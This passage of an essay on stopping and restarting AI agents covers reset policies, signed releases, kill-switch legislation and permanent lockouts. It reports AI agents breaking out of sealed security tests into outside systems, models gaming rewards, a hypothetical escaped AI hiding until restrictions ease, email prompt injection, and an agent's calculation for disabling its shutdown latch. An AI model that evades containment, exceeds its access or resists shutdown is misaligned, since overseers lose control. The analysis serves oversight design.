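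OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a selective gate called auto-review. A second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran this reviewer on a sample of the agents' recorded sessions. In preliminary experiments it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session, though recordings can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal. The gate was absent during the attack because the tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers.

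### The Hugging Face incident

The attack began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's responders traced it to the test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In terms of the timing condition, the slow step on June 27 was the decision, which was also wrong.

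According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' heavy activity knocked out a shared internal server late on July 4 (all times are in UTC). OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 on July 6. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on July 8. The repair had closed one route, but the people who led it didn't know how significant the agents' earlier behaviour had been.

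The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to 13, when Hugging Face cut off access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The full count was about 17,600 actions starting on July 9, an average of about one every 20 seconds, which is far slower than the hundred agents in the exposure formula. At that rate, the agents would have taken only about 80 actions during a 30-minute response, though they may well have worked in bursts.

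Each stage of the intrusion had its own deadline for a response, and the deadlines were hours apart. At 04:38 on July 11, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal information to the agents. By 05:04, they had shared production credentials with one another. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the time from that first foothold to administrator control of several server clusters at under 13 hours. A response an hour after the first disclosure would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but could have prevented what followed.

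Nobody at OpenAI responded during the attack because nobody there knew it was happening. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident.

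By then the agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert that led to their discovery came at 12:03 on July 19. The agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store at 14:43 and took control of an underlying machine at 15:59. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, 100 agents each taking two actions a second would take four million actions.

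The stop itself also took days. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test by July 20, and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version of the model still running with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. For an AI system with many copies, settling can be the longest part of the response, and the operator can't finish it without a complete list of what is running. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt test runs across the company by type of agent, test or workload.

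OpenAI has also set a target for its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This second target reverses the burden of proof from June 27, because staff should now pause the activity when they are unsure.

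If both periods run in full, the pause comes an hour after the monitor finds the problem. On July 19, that would have been 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. The hundred agents in the formula would still take 720,000 actions in that hour. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate is probably favourable, because the company has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

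OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that safeguards need to work at the speed of the agents themselves. Human response targets of 30 minutes don't meet that standard. The part of the company's plan that comes closest is a mechanism, still in development, that would end a test automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. Like an expiring lease, it would take effect without anyone ordering it.

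## Who may release the latch, and on what evidence

Stopping a system in time achieves little if someone restarts it too early, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Any latch that people can release needs a reset policy that specifies who may reset it, what they must show first, how long they must wait, how much the reset restores, and how many resets they get. A designer who never considers these questions still ends up with an answer to each. The table gives the answers for a household breaker and for the original version of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down.

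| | Household breaker | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who may reset | Anyone who can reach the panel | A pilot letting go of a trim switch, usually for another reason |
| What they must show | Nothing | Nothing |
| How long they wait | A minute or so, while the metal strip cools | Five seconds |
| What comes back | The whole circuit | The power to issue another full nose-down command |
| How many resets | No limit | No limit |

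The breaker can afford such loose answers because a second trip does little harm. MCAS couldn't, because the effects of its activations added up.

### Buttons, padlocks and reactors

A factory's emergency stop button stays down after someone hits it. According to *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, published by the US standards agency NIST, European rules require that the stop order hold until someone specifically overrides it, and that disengaging the button not restart the machine. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, has the same two requirements, according to the safety consultants Bumpus and O'Donovan. An operator typically twists the button to release it and then has to give a separate start command.

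Releasing the button means that the emergency is over, but a colleague may still have a hand in the rollers. The machine therefore needs a separate start button, which a person presses only when everyone is ready for it to move. Under international standards for machine controls, a manual reset should work only when every safeguard is operating, and the reset control should be outside the danger zone, where the person using it can see that nobody is inside.

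Lifting an AI agent's suspension should be a separate step from restarting its work. If one command does both, the scheduler may resume the queue where it stopped, beginning with the action that tripped the latch, such as a deletion. A safer reset leaves the agent idle so that somebody can review the queue before giving the start command.

Maintenance workers also risk someone else starting the machine while they are inside it. The US federal regulation *29 CFR 1910.147* addresses this with locks that hold a switch or valve in its safe position. Only the worker who put a lock on may take it off. When several people work on one machine, each hangs a padlock on a shared clasp, and the machine stays off until the last padlock is removed. According to the Teamsters' *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout–LOTO)*, the employer's procedure must cover inspecting the machine, notifying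 employees and getting them into a safe position before the last lock comes off.

This rule gives control of the reset to the person whom a mistaken restart would injure. A production manager who is losing money during the shutdown cannot remove the lock. If a worker has gone home without removing a lock, the employer may remove it, but must first check that the worker has left the site and make every reasonable effort to contact them. The worker must also know about the removal before starting work there again.

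Companies could copy this when an agent damages something that belongs to another team. If an agent has corrupted the billing records, for example, the billing team could hold one of the locks. This is harder to do when the people at risk are outside the company. Hugging Face had a lot to lose from OpenAI's restart on July 7, but it didn't know there was anything to lock.

US regulations require the safety systems of nuclear reactors to meet the engineering standard IEEE 603. Under that standard, a protective action that has begun must continue to completion, and only a deliberate act by an operator may return the safety system to normal. The action must finish because it often removes the reading that triggered it. For example, emergency pumps may start because the pressure in the reactor has dropped, and the water they inject raises the pressure again. If the pumps stopped at that point,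 the reactor would start losing pressure again. Similarly, if an operator is revoking the credentials of 700 agents and the alarms stop after the first 300, the revocation should still continue through the whole list.

A completed shutdown doesn't show that a plant is ready to restart. On February 22, 1983, the automatic shutdown at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed, but an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. Nobody noticed the failure, and the plant went back into operation. Three days later the automatic system failed again, and the operators stopped the reactor about 30 seconds later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded with Generic Letter 83-28, which asked every plant to show how it analyses an unplanned shutdown and decides whether a restart is safe. That analysis has to cover whether the protective equipment worked, as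 well as why the plant had to shut down.

The same check makes sense for AI. If an agent stopped halfway through something dangerous, its operator should find out whether the monitor stopped it or it ran out of budget. If it ran out of budget, the latch has not yet worked.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. The reset policy played a large part in these accidents, which Leveson and Turner reconstructed in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

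The machine had two ways of stopping when its software found a fault. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset of the machine. A "treatment pause" kept all the settings, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, P for "proceed". The machine allowed five pauses before it forced a suspend.

In July 1985 a woman in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds, paused, and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P four times, with the same result each time, and after the fifth pause the machine suspended itself. A technician found nothing wrong. The patient complained of a burning sensation, and AECL later estimated that she had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

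Operators routinely pressed P. The machine stopped often, usually without harming anyone, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. Most faults appeared as the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. The limit of five resets worked as designed, but it couldn't protect against harm on the first attempt.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistyped the type of beam, quickly corrected the entry, and started the treatment. The machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The beam had been so strong that it overwhelmed the sensors, which registered very little of it. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator had only the display to go by. The operator pressed P to continue. The second burst hit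 the patient as he was trying to get off the table, and he died five months later.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back into use on April 7. Four days later, "Malfunction 54" appeared again during another patient's treatment, and that patient died within a month. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the fault occurred only when someone edited the settings very fast, which the engineers had not done because they lacked the operator's daily practice.

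Two of the five choices went badly wrong here. The machine classified which faults were minor enough to clear with the P key, although it had misread what made them serious. The evidence for release was also weak both times. The first release relied on a display fed by overwhelmed sensors, and the second on a failed attempt to reproduce the fault. Failing to find a fault is reassuring only if the search would probably have found one that existed.

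AECL's eventual correction plan turned every interruption related to dose measurement into a suspend and required operators to re-enter all settings before restarting. Agent software that shows a "continue" button after an unexplained error still offers the equivalent of the P key.

### A release that the system cannot forge

An agent with access to its own settings might release its own latch, which the Therac-25 could not do because an operator had to press the P key. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a release that only a named person can give, using a digital signature. The person signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the signed text is changed.

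In this design, a monitor scores how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline, and the system halts if the score crosses a threshold. A short-lived halt goes to an automatic recovery routine. A persistent one has to go to a person, because the system may not alter its own baseline to make the score look better. The release then takes three steps:

1. The system assembles an evidence record. It holds the drift score, the time, the cause, a unique number, and digital fingerprints of the baseline and the agent's action log.
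2. A registered person adds a name, a decision, a reason and a scope, and signs everything together. The decision may be to resume once within that scope, to bar the action permanently, or to change the baseline.
3. The software checks that the signature is valid, that the signer is on the register and still authorised, that the evidence is recent, and that nobody has used this record before.

The last of those checks limits each signature to one reset. When Fernandez switched it off and submitted the same approval 1,000 times, the software accepted it every time. With the check on, the software accepted only the first submission.

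Fernandez tested the main design in ten simulated runs, which produced 3,812 halts. The recovery routine cleared 2,012 of them and the other 1,800 ended with a signed decision, so none remained open. In a separate test, the software rejected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse an approval. These results show that the cryptography works, but not how well people would use the design, because no people took part. A preset rule made the decisions, and a mock model stood in for the agent. The first version of the rule approved all 1,800 halts. A stricter version approved 1,037, refused 727 and changed the baseline for 36.

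Fernandez acknowledges the scheme's main limits, which are that a thief with a stolen key can sign a valid release, and so can a rightful signer who is careless or malicious. The scheme establishes who made the decision, so that nobody can later deny it, but it doesn't establish whether the decision was good.

Another weakness is that the system under suspicion writes the evidence record. Fernandez's proof that nobody can forge a release assumes an attacker who can write any evidence and lacks only the secret key. It doesn't rule out a compromised system showing an honest signer a false record. With such a scheme, the hospital in Tyler could have proved that the operator had pressed P, but the display would still have been wrong. The evidence should therefore come from a monitor that the agent can't reach.

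The other weakness is the deadline for signing. In the tests, the software rejected any evidence record more than 300 seconds old, to stop people reusing old approvals. The record is timestamped at the halt, so a person would have five minutes to investigate and sign. An operator who wants a thorough investigation would have to extend the limit or have the system produce a new record once the signer is ready.

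### How many signatures

For more serious decisions, Fernandez's scheme can require signatures from *k* of the *n* people on the register. In Fernandez's 7,000 trials with three registered signers, the software accepted every release with enough valid signatures and rejected every one in which a signature was missing, forged or counted twice.

Requiring more signatures makes stolen keys less useful, but it also makes a legitimate reset slower. Suppose there are three signers, each with a 1 per cent chance that somebody has stolen their key and an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within an hour. How carefully they read also matters. In the exercise with paid testers, people let 86 per cent of plainly dangerous commands through, so suppose that each signer approves a dangerous release at that rate. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

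| Signatures needed, out of three | Stolen keys are enough | Enough signers reachable in an hour | Signers approve a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Two | 0.03% | 90% | 95% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 51% | 64% |

The last column assumes that whoever wants the reset may ask all three people. In that case, requiring two signatures out of three is worse than relying on one designated signer, who would approve 86 per cent of the time, because the person asking can ignore one refusal. A two-of-three rule protects well against a thief but poorly against haste. The maintenance workers' clasp avoids this problem because any one padlock keeps the machine off. A company could get most of the protection against both by requiring two signatures and letting any registered signer block the release.

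Even the 64 per cent is probably optimistic, because three signers who read the same summary will tend to make the same mistake. Giving each signer something different to check would be more useful, for example the logs, the repair, and the permissions the agent will get back.

### Accidents and adversaries

How strict a reset needs to be depends on why the system had to stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, distinguishes accidental incidents from adversarial ones.

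In an accidental incident, no system is trying to escape. For example, many AI systems might react to one another so fast that they drain a financial market of cash before anyone can step in. Breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. In an adversarial incident, an AI system is working against the people who control it. Each restriction should then stay in place until those people have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it earlier brings back the original danger.

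A contained system might prepare for its release. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, an AI system has hidden pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the authorities are easing the restrictions, the program restarts the system. Waiting does not help, because the system stays dormant until the restrictions appear to be easing.

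Waiting helps when the trouble comes from people. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so trading can resume after a short pause at most twice. The pauses work because traders can use the time to read, think and find buyers. Waiting 15 minutes doesn't help an AI agent with a bad instruction in its notes, because the instruction will still be there.

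Gruetzemacher also cites the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor as a model for the quick kind. The comparison fits badly because a plant must analyse the shutdown before it restarts. It would be better for systems to restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, even after an accident, and stay there until verification is complete.

The distinction is hard to apply because somebody has to apply it when they know least. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories overlap, and leaves the detection and verification of incidents outside the framework. Some of the incidents so far fit neither category well. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to a poor test setup, and partly to the models' motivated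 reasoning about whether the systems were real and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A quick reset would have been a mistake, even though this wasn't a rebellion.

When the cause is unclear, the costs can decide. If another day of lockout costs *H*, a wrong release costs *L*, and the chance that the system is adversarial is *p*, then a day's delay that would settle the matter is worthwhile whenever

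*p* > *H* / *L*

If a day's delay costs $20,000 and a wrong release costs $5 million, releasing the latch immediately makes sense only when the chance of a wrong release is below 0.4 per cent. Few operators could honestly put the chance that low for an agent that has just tried to get round its restrictions, but they often could for one that hit a spending limit on an expensive but ordinary job.

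### How AI companies have restarted

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, 2026, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Before it restarted the internal ones, it built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent records for other escapes and moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation.

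Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Most of this training has resumed. Some environments, the settings in which the model practices these tasks, remain paused until a person has reviewed them, and others until an improved classifier is ready. Anthropic therefore lifted the stop in parts, each with its own condition.

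An earlier case shows that a reset can take a system back to a point before it stopped. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to game its rewards. It discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the behaviour again when training resumed.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Every repaired environment needed a new certification. But the company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for too long. Dismissing a warning has the same effect as a reset and usually takes much less effort. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria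 for dismissals, which a reset policy that covers only the official release would miss.

On October 9 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having earlier done so only for some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. It had found Claude models submitting real forms on public websites and exploiting a flaw in a university's server. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* both report that the suspension will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour.

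This is a real release condition, and it names the right thing to test. It doesn't put a number on "reliably", though, and the company that wants the access back is also the one that decides whether it has met the condition. Anthropic tested its new measures against the reported cases, and they blocked every one. How much that proves depends on the number of cases. If the measures miss a share *m* of such behaviour, the chance that they catch *n* independent cases in a row is

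(1 − *m*)ⁿ

With 20 cases and no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take 299 cases without a miss. The cases would also have to be ones the engineers had not studied, because engineers who have studied an incident will naturally build something that stops it.

OpenAI has set its own conditions for resuming training. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so that smaller runs could first provide "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On September 2 an internal research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.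 Training resumed on October 1 with extra safeguards and no internet access, according to Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Removing internet access may have made those vulnerabilities less serious, but a search for them is more useful before a restart than after it.

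OpenAI restored only limited access to another internal model after improving its safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company saw no serious attempt to bypass them in the following weeks, and that it adjusted its initial, deliberately cautious controls to cause fewer interruptions.

A stopped agent produces no evidence about itself. Limited access helps by letting the operator observe the agent while it can do little damage, for example by allowing it to read files but not change them, or to spend $10 a day instead of $10,000. Each week of good behavior can then justify the next permission. However, the evidence covers only what the agent was allowed to do, so a month of reading files carefully proves little about how it will handle payments. An agent that can tell it is on probation may also behave better than it otherwise would.

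### A government order and how it ends

One argument for putting a government in charge of the stop is that companies can change their own conditions whenever they like. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

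The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had happened, such as an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or causing at least ten deaths through behaviour its developer didn't intend. Incidents in structured testing wouldn't count. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could require a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the system's telemetry (its operating records) and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The government would verify this by audit or inspection. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

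Preserving the weights keeps a later restart possible and saves the evidence. But the bill contains no test for lifting an order. It doesn't set an expiry date, list what the company must show, or require the Secretary to review the order. The Secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but the bill doesn't specify when the Secretary must do so.

The bill does let the company appeal the order itself. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no response counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

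These deadlines suit a company that thinks the order was wrong, but they don't help one that accepts the order and fixes the problem. In June 2026, under other powers, the government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. The restrictions ended on June 30, 18 days after the order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Under the bill, the time for asking the Secretary to reconsider would have run out on June 14, before there was a repair to show. Anthropic could have gone to the appeals court until August 11, but the court would have reviewed the original order, which may have been justified when it was issued.

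A short amendment could fix this by letting the company apply for release whenever it has new evidence and requiring the Secretary to answer in writing within a fixed time. The Secretary would have to say which part of the original danger remains. The bill should probably keep its rule that silence means refusal, since otherwise an overworked agency could release a dangerous system by missing a deadline. That rule would be less harsh if the company could reapply.

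There may still be time to change the AI kill switch bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it.

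## Should a lockout be permanent?

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could last indefinitely, but the Secretary could still withdraw it. Nobody can release a permanent lockout, so getting the service back means building or authorising a new system. The thermal fuse in a hair dryer works this way, and nobody minds much because a hair dryer is cheap. An AI system costs far more to replace, so permanence needs a stronger case. That case has four premises:

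1. Once a system has tripped its latch, later good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe.
2. Every reset gives the system another chance to get past the check, and the chances add up.
3. People under pressure reset too soon.
4. A wrong stop costs less than a wrong restart.

If all four hold without exception, the right number of resets is zero.

### Good behaviour after a trip

Suppose an agent tries to delete some backups. Its operator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has a lasting tendency to do such things, which would show on one day in a hundred. After 30 days without another incident, that chance falls only to about 16 per cent, because even an agent with the tendency would have a 74 per cent chance of staying clean for that long. If the agent can tell that it is on probation and behaves well for that reason, the clean days are not evidence either way and the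 estimate stays at 20 per cent.

Evidence other than good behaviour can also justify trust. Suppose a pressure interlock trips at a chemical plant and a technician finds that its sensor reads one bar too high. Replacing the sensor restores confidence, and nobody has to watch the reactor for a month first.

A diagnosis can be wrong, especially when everyone hopes for a harmless one. A good way to test it is to restore the suspected cause and see whether the fault returns. The hospital in Tyler finally identified the Therac-25's fault this way. If an operator suspects that hidden instructions on a web page caused the attempted deletion, it can run isolated copies of the agent with and without the page. If the copies without the page never attempt a deletion in 50 runs, the true rate without it is probably below 6 per cent. The agent's readiness to obey a web page would still need fixing, but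 the operator would know what to fix. A permanent lockout treats this agent the same as one whose behaviour nobody can explain.

### Repeated chances

An agent's chances of getting past a check add up over repeated attempts in the same way as a monitor's false alarms. If the attempts are independent, a check that stops 95 per cent of them lets at least one of 20 through with a probability of 64 per cent. If the first catch ends all attempts, the agent succeeds only if its very first attempt gets through, which has a probability of 5 per cent. A limited number of resets falls between the two, assuming the agent keeps trying:

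| Catches before the lockout becomes permanent | Chance that an attempt gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. The check may always miss one kind of command and always catch the others. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent's preferred command is the kind it misses, repeating that command 20 times still gives a 5 per cent chance of success, and a permanent lockout gains nothing. An agent that learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed than the table shows. If the check's miss rate rises from 5 per cent to 10, 15 and then 20 per cent as the agent rewords its request, the chance of success within four attempts is 42 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for independent attempts.

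The danger the table describes comes from resetting without repairing anything. If repairs halve the miss rate before each reset, from 5 per cent to 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, the total risk stays below 10 per cent however many resets there are, because these figures add up to less than that.

Few operators could show that they had halved a miss rate, because measuring a low rate takes hundreds of fresh test cases. Until they have run those tests, it is safer to assume that the repair changed nothing. Under that assumption, an operator willing to accept a 10 per cent chance of one success could allow one reset but not two. This supports a strict limit on resets, which can be above zero if the operator can tolerate some risk.

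### Pressure to reset

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) asks what people would do after a powerful AI system had triggered its own shutdown. They might study what happened and continue only once they understood it. Or they might switch the system back on with a slightly weaker safeguard after each shutdown, while competing developers took bigger and bigger risks. A permanent lockout prevents people from resetting the system under this competitive pressure.

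A milder remedy is to let only someone who loses nothing while the system is off reset it, as factories do when they let only the maintenance worker remove the padlock. The system can then be released after a real repair. This works less well once a whole economy relies on the system, because everyone loses something while it is off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative.

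Making a lockout permanent doesn't remove commercial pressure either. Someone must still authorise a replacement, and a company in a hurry could load the same model into a new system under a new name. If one trip would destroy a system worth $2 million, its engineers also have a good reason to set the trip point too high or leave out the latch. A permanent lockout therefore needs rules for approving a replacement that are at least as strict as a reset policy, and someone other than the system's owner should set the trip point.

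### The cost of a wrong stop

With a day of lockout costing $20,000 and a wrong release costing $5 million, another day's investigation was worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong release exceeded 0.4 per cent. Permanence has to pass a much harder test. If replacing the system costs *V* and a wrong release costs *L*, then scrapping the system is better than releasing it only when the chance *p* that it is dangerous satisfies

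*p* > *V* / *L*

If a replacement costs $2 million, that chance has to be above 40 per cent. Between 0.4 and 40 per cent, the operator should keep the system locked and keep investigating. After 100 days the delay will have cost as much as a replacement, and the operator may decide, with 100 days of evidence, to give up on the system. A permanent latch forces that decision at the moment of the trip, when the operator knows least.

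A wrong stop can also do more harm than a wrong restart. If an AI system dispatches ambulances and nothing else can do the job, a false trip may kill people. Conitzer imagines people becoming extremely dependent on an AI that works well for years and then shuts down. They could go back to an earlier model, but only if the shutdown didn't cause damage too quickly. A fallback makes a stop tolerable, but after a permanent lockout it has to do the system's job until a replacement is ready, which may take much longer than an investigation.

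### Lockouts that outsiders provoke

A permanent lockout also lets anyone who can trigger it disable the system for good. Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so a stranger who knows the username can lock the owner out on purpose. The damage is small because the lock usually expires or the owner can clear it by email. If the lock were permanent, the stranger could take away the owner's access forever in a few seconds.

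An AI agent that reads incoming email has the same weakness. A competitor could send it a message with hidden instructions to make a forbidden payment. The gate would refuse the payment, but the latch would trip and stop the agent. Suppose one message in a hundred trips the latch. If each trip stops the agent for an hour, the attacker needs about 100 messages for each hour of disruption, and each message gives the operator another chance to trace or block the sender. If the lockout is permanent, 300 messages give a 95 per cent chance of shutting the agent down.

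An agent that strangers can steer into a forbidden payment isn't safe to run, so stopping it is justified. But the operator can repair how the agent handles email, and a permanent lockout would mean losing the agent over a fault that can be fixed. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing a permanent lockout only for conditions that outsiders can't cause. They can also limit the lockout to the session that read the message. Permanently ending that session does little harm, because the next one starts without the message.

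### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

A very short pause can be enough to stop a chain reaction. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell steeply within minutes, as did the price of the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. Many traders had left stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the market for the E-mini, described what followed to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*.

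One stop order, to sell 150 contracts at 1062, pushed the price down to 1060.25. That set off more stop orders, which pushed the price to 1059. Another order for 150 contracts then took it to 1056, and more stop orders were waiting below. At 1:45:28 p.m. Chicago time, the exchange's software stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still cancel or change their orders and enter most kinds of new ones. Trading reopened at 1056.75, and over the next three minutes the price rose more than 40 points to 1097.

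The pause interrupted the chain of sales and gave buyers time to arrive. No trader's equipment needed repair, so there was no reason to stop trading for longer. A permanent halt would have destroyed a market that needed to pause for only a few seconds.

Duffy had an interest in crediting his company's software, and one event can't show that prices would have kept falling without it. A fund that tracks the same index began rising at almost the same moment on exchanges that had no such pause. That doesn't settle whether the pause stopped the fall, because traders who buy in one market and sell in the other keep the two prices close together. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. In that case, the reason for selling would remain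 when trading resumed.

A pause can fail if it covers only one route. That same afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 1:46:10. Duffy believes that orders then went to other trading venues with no comparable protection, and at 1:47:54 Accenture's shares traded at one cent.

Some AI failures are chain reactions of this kind. For example, two companies' purchasing agents might keep outbidding each other, and a short pause that lets either company withdraw its bid would end the problem.

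### Hardware that erases its keys

Permanent lockouts already work well in hardware security modules, which are computers built to use secret keys without revealing them. Banks use these modules to store the keys that protect card payments. In the most secure models, a fine mesh of wires surrounds the circuits. If someone drills through the case, the module erases its keys, and no password or signature can bring them back. The US government's standard for such equipment, FIPS 140, requires this kind of response at its highest security level.

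A bank's hardware security module that locks permanently when it detects tampering avoids most of the objections to permanence. Normal work never involves drilling into the case, so false trips are rare, although extreme cold or a failing battery can cause one. The bank keeps protected copies of its keys in other modules, so it loses one device but no data. A thief can trigger the lockout, but gains only an unusable device, and the other modules keep working. Staff can't be pressured into an early reset because the module has no reset.

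An operator could similarly protect an AI model by encrypting its weights and keeping the key in such a module. Erasing the only key would make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, even copies the operator had lost track of. It would not affect running copies, whose weights are normally decrypted, or stolen unencrypted copies. It would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the weights while it is under an order. It would be better to erase the keys on every machine that serves users and leave one encrypted copy with a body that can study the model but not deploy it.

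Permanent lockout suits sessions, credentials and individual machines because they are easy to replace. For a model that took months to train, an indefinite lockout with a demanding release condition gives most of the same protection and still lets operators correct a mistake.

Plans for much larger emergencies also stop short of permanent measures. Gruetzemacher accepts that indefinite containment would certainly neutralise an escaped AI system, but at an extreme cost if it meant keeping computer networks disconnected. People would be tempted to reconnect them, because an AI system in hiding would probably stay quiet. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the system had been neutralised, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025),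 in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out how governments could stop dangerous AI development worldwide, but they want the halt to be reversible once safety is assured.

### A system that can foresee its lockout

A capable agent may take the possibility of a lockout into account when it plans. Suppose an agent has 100 periods left to run, and each is worth 1 by whatever measure it maximises. It would lose 2 from a two-period pause and 100 from a permanent lockout. If it would lose 10 by disabling the latch, it is better off doing so when the chance of a permanent lockout is above 10 per cent. Disabling the latch to avoid a pause would leave it worse off, because it would lose only 2 even if the pause were certain.

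These figures apply to an agent that cares only about the total value of the periods in which it is running, and that counts late periods as much as early ones. If each period instead counts 10 per cent less than the one before, all 100 periods together are worth about 10, and the agent no longer gains by disabling the latch. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves more generally that more patient agents will give up more to control whether someone presses their shutdown button. The loss also shrinks if the agent's goal is a finished task and a replacement could finish it equally well.

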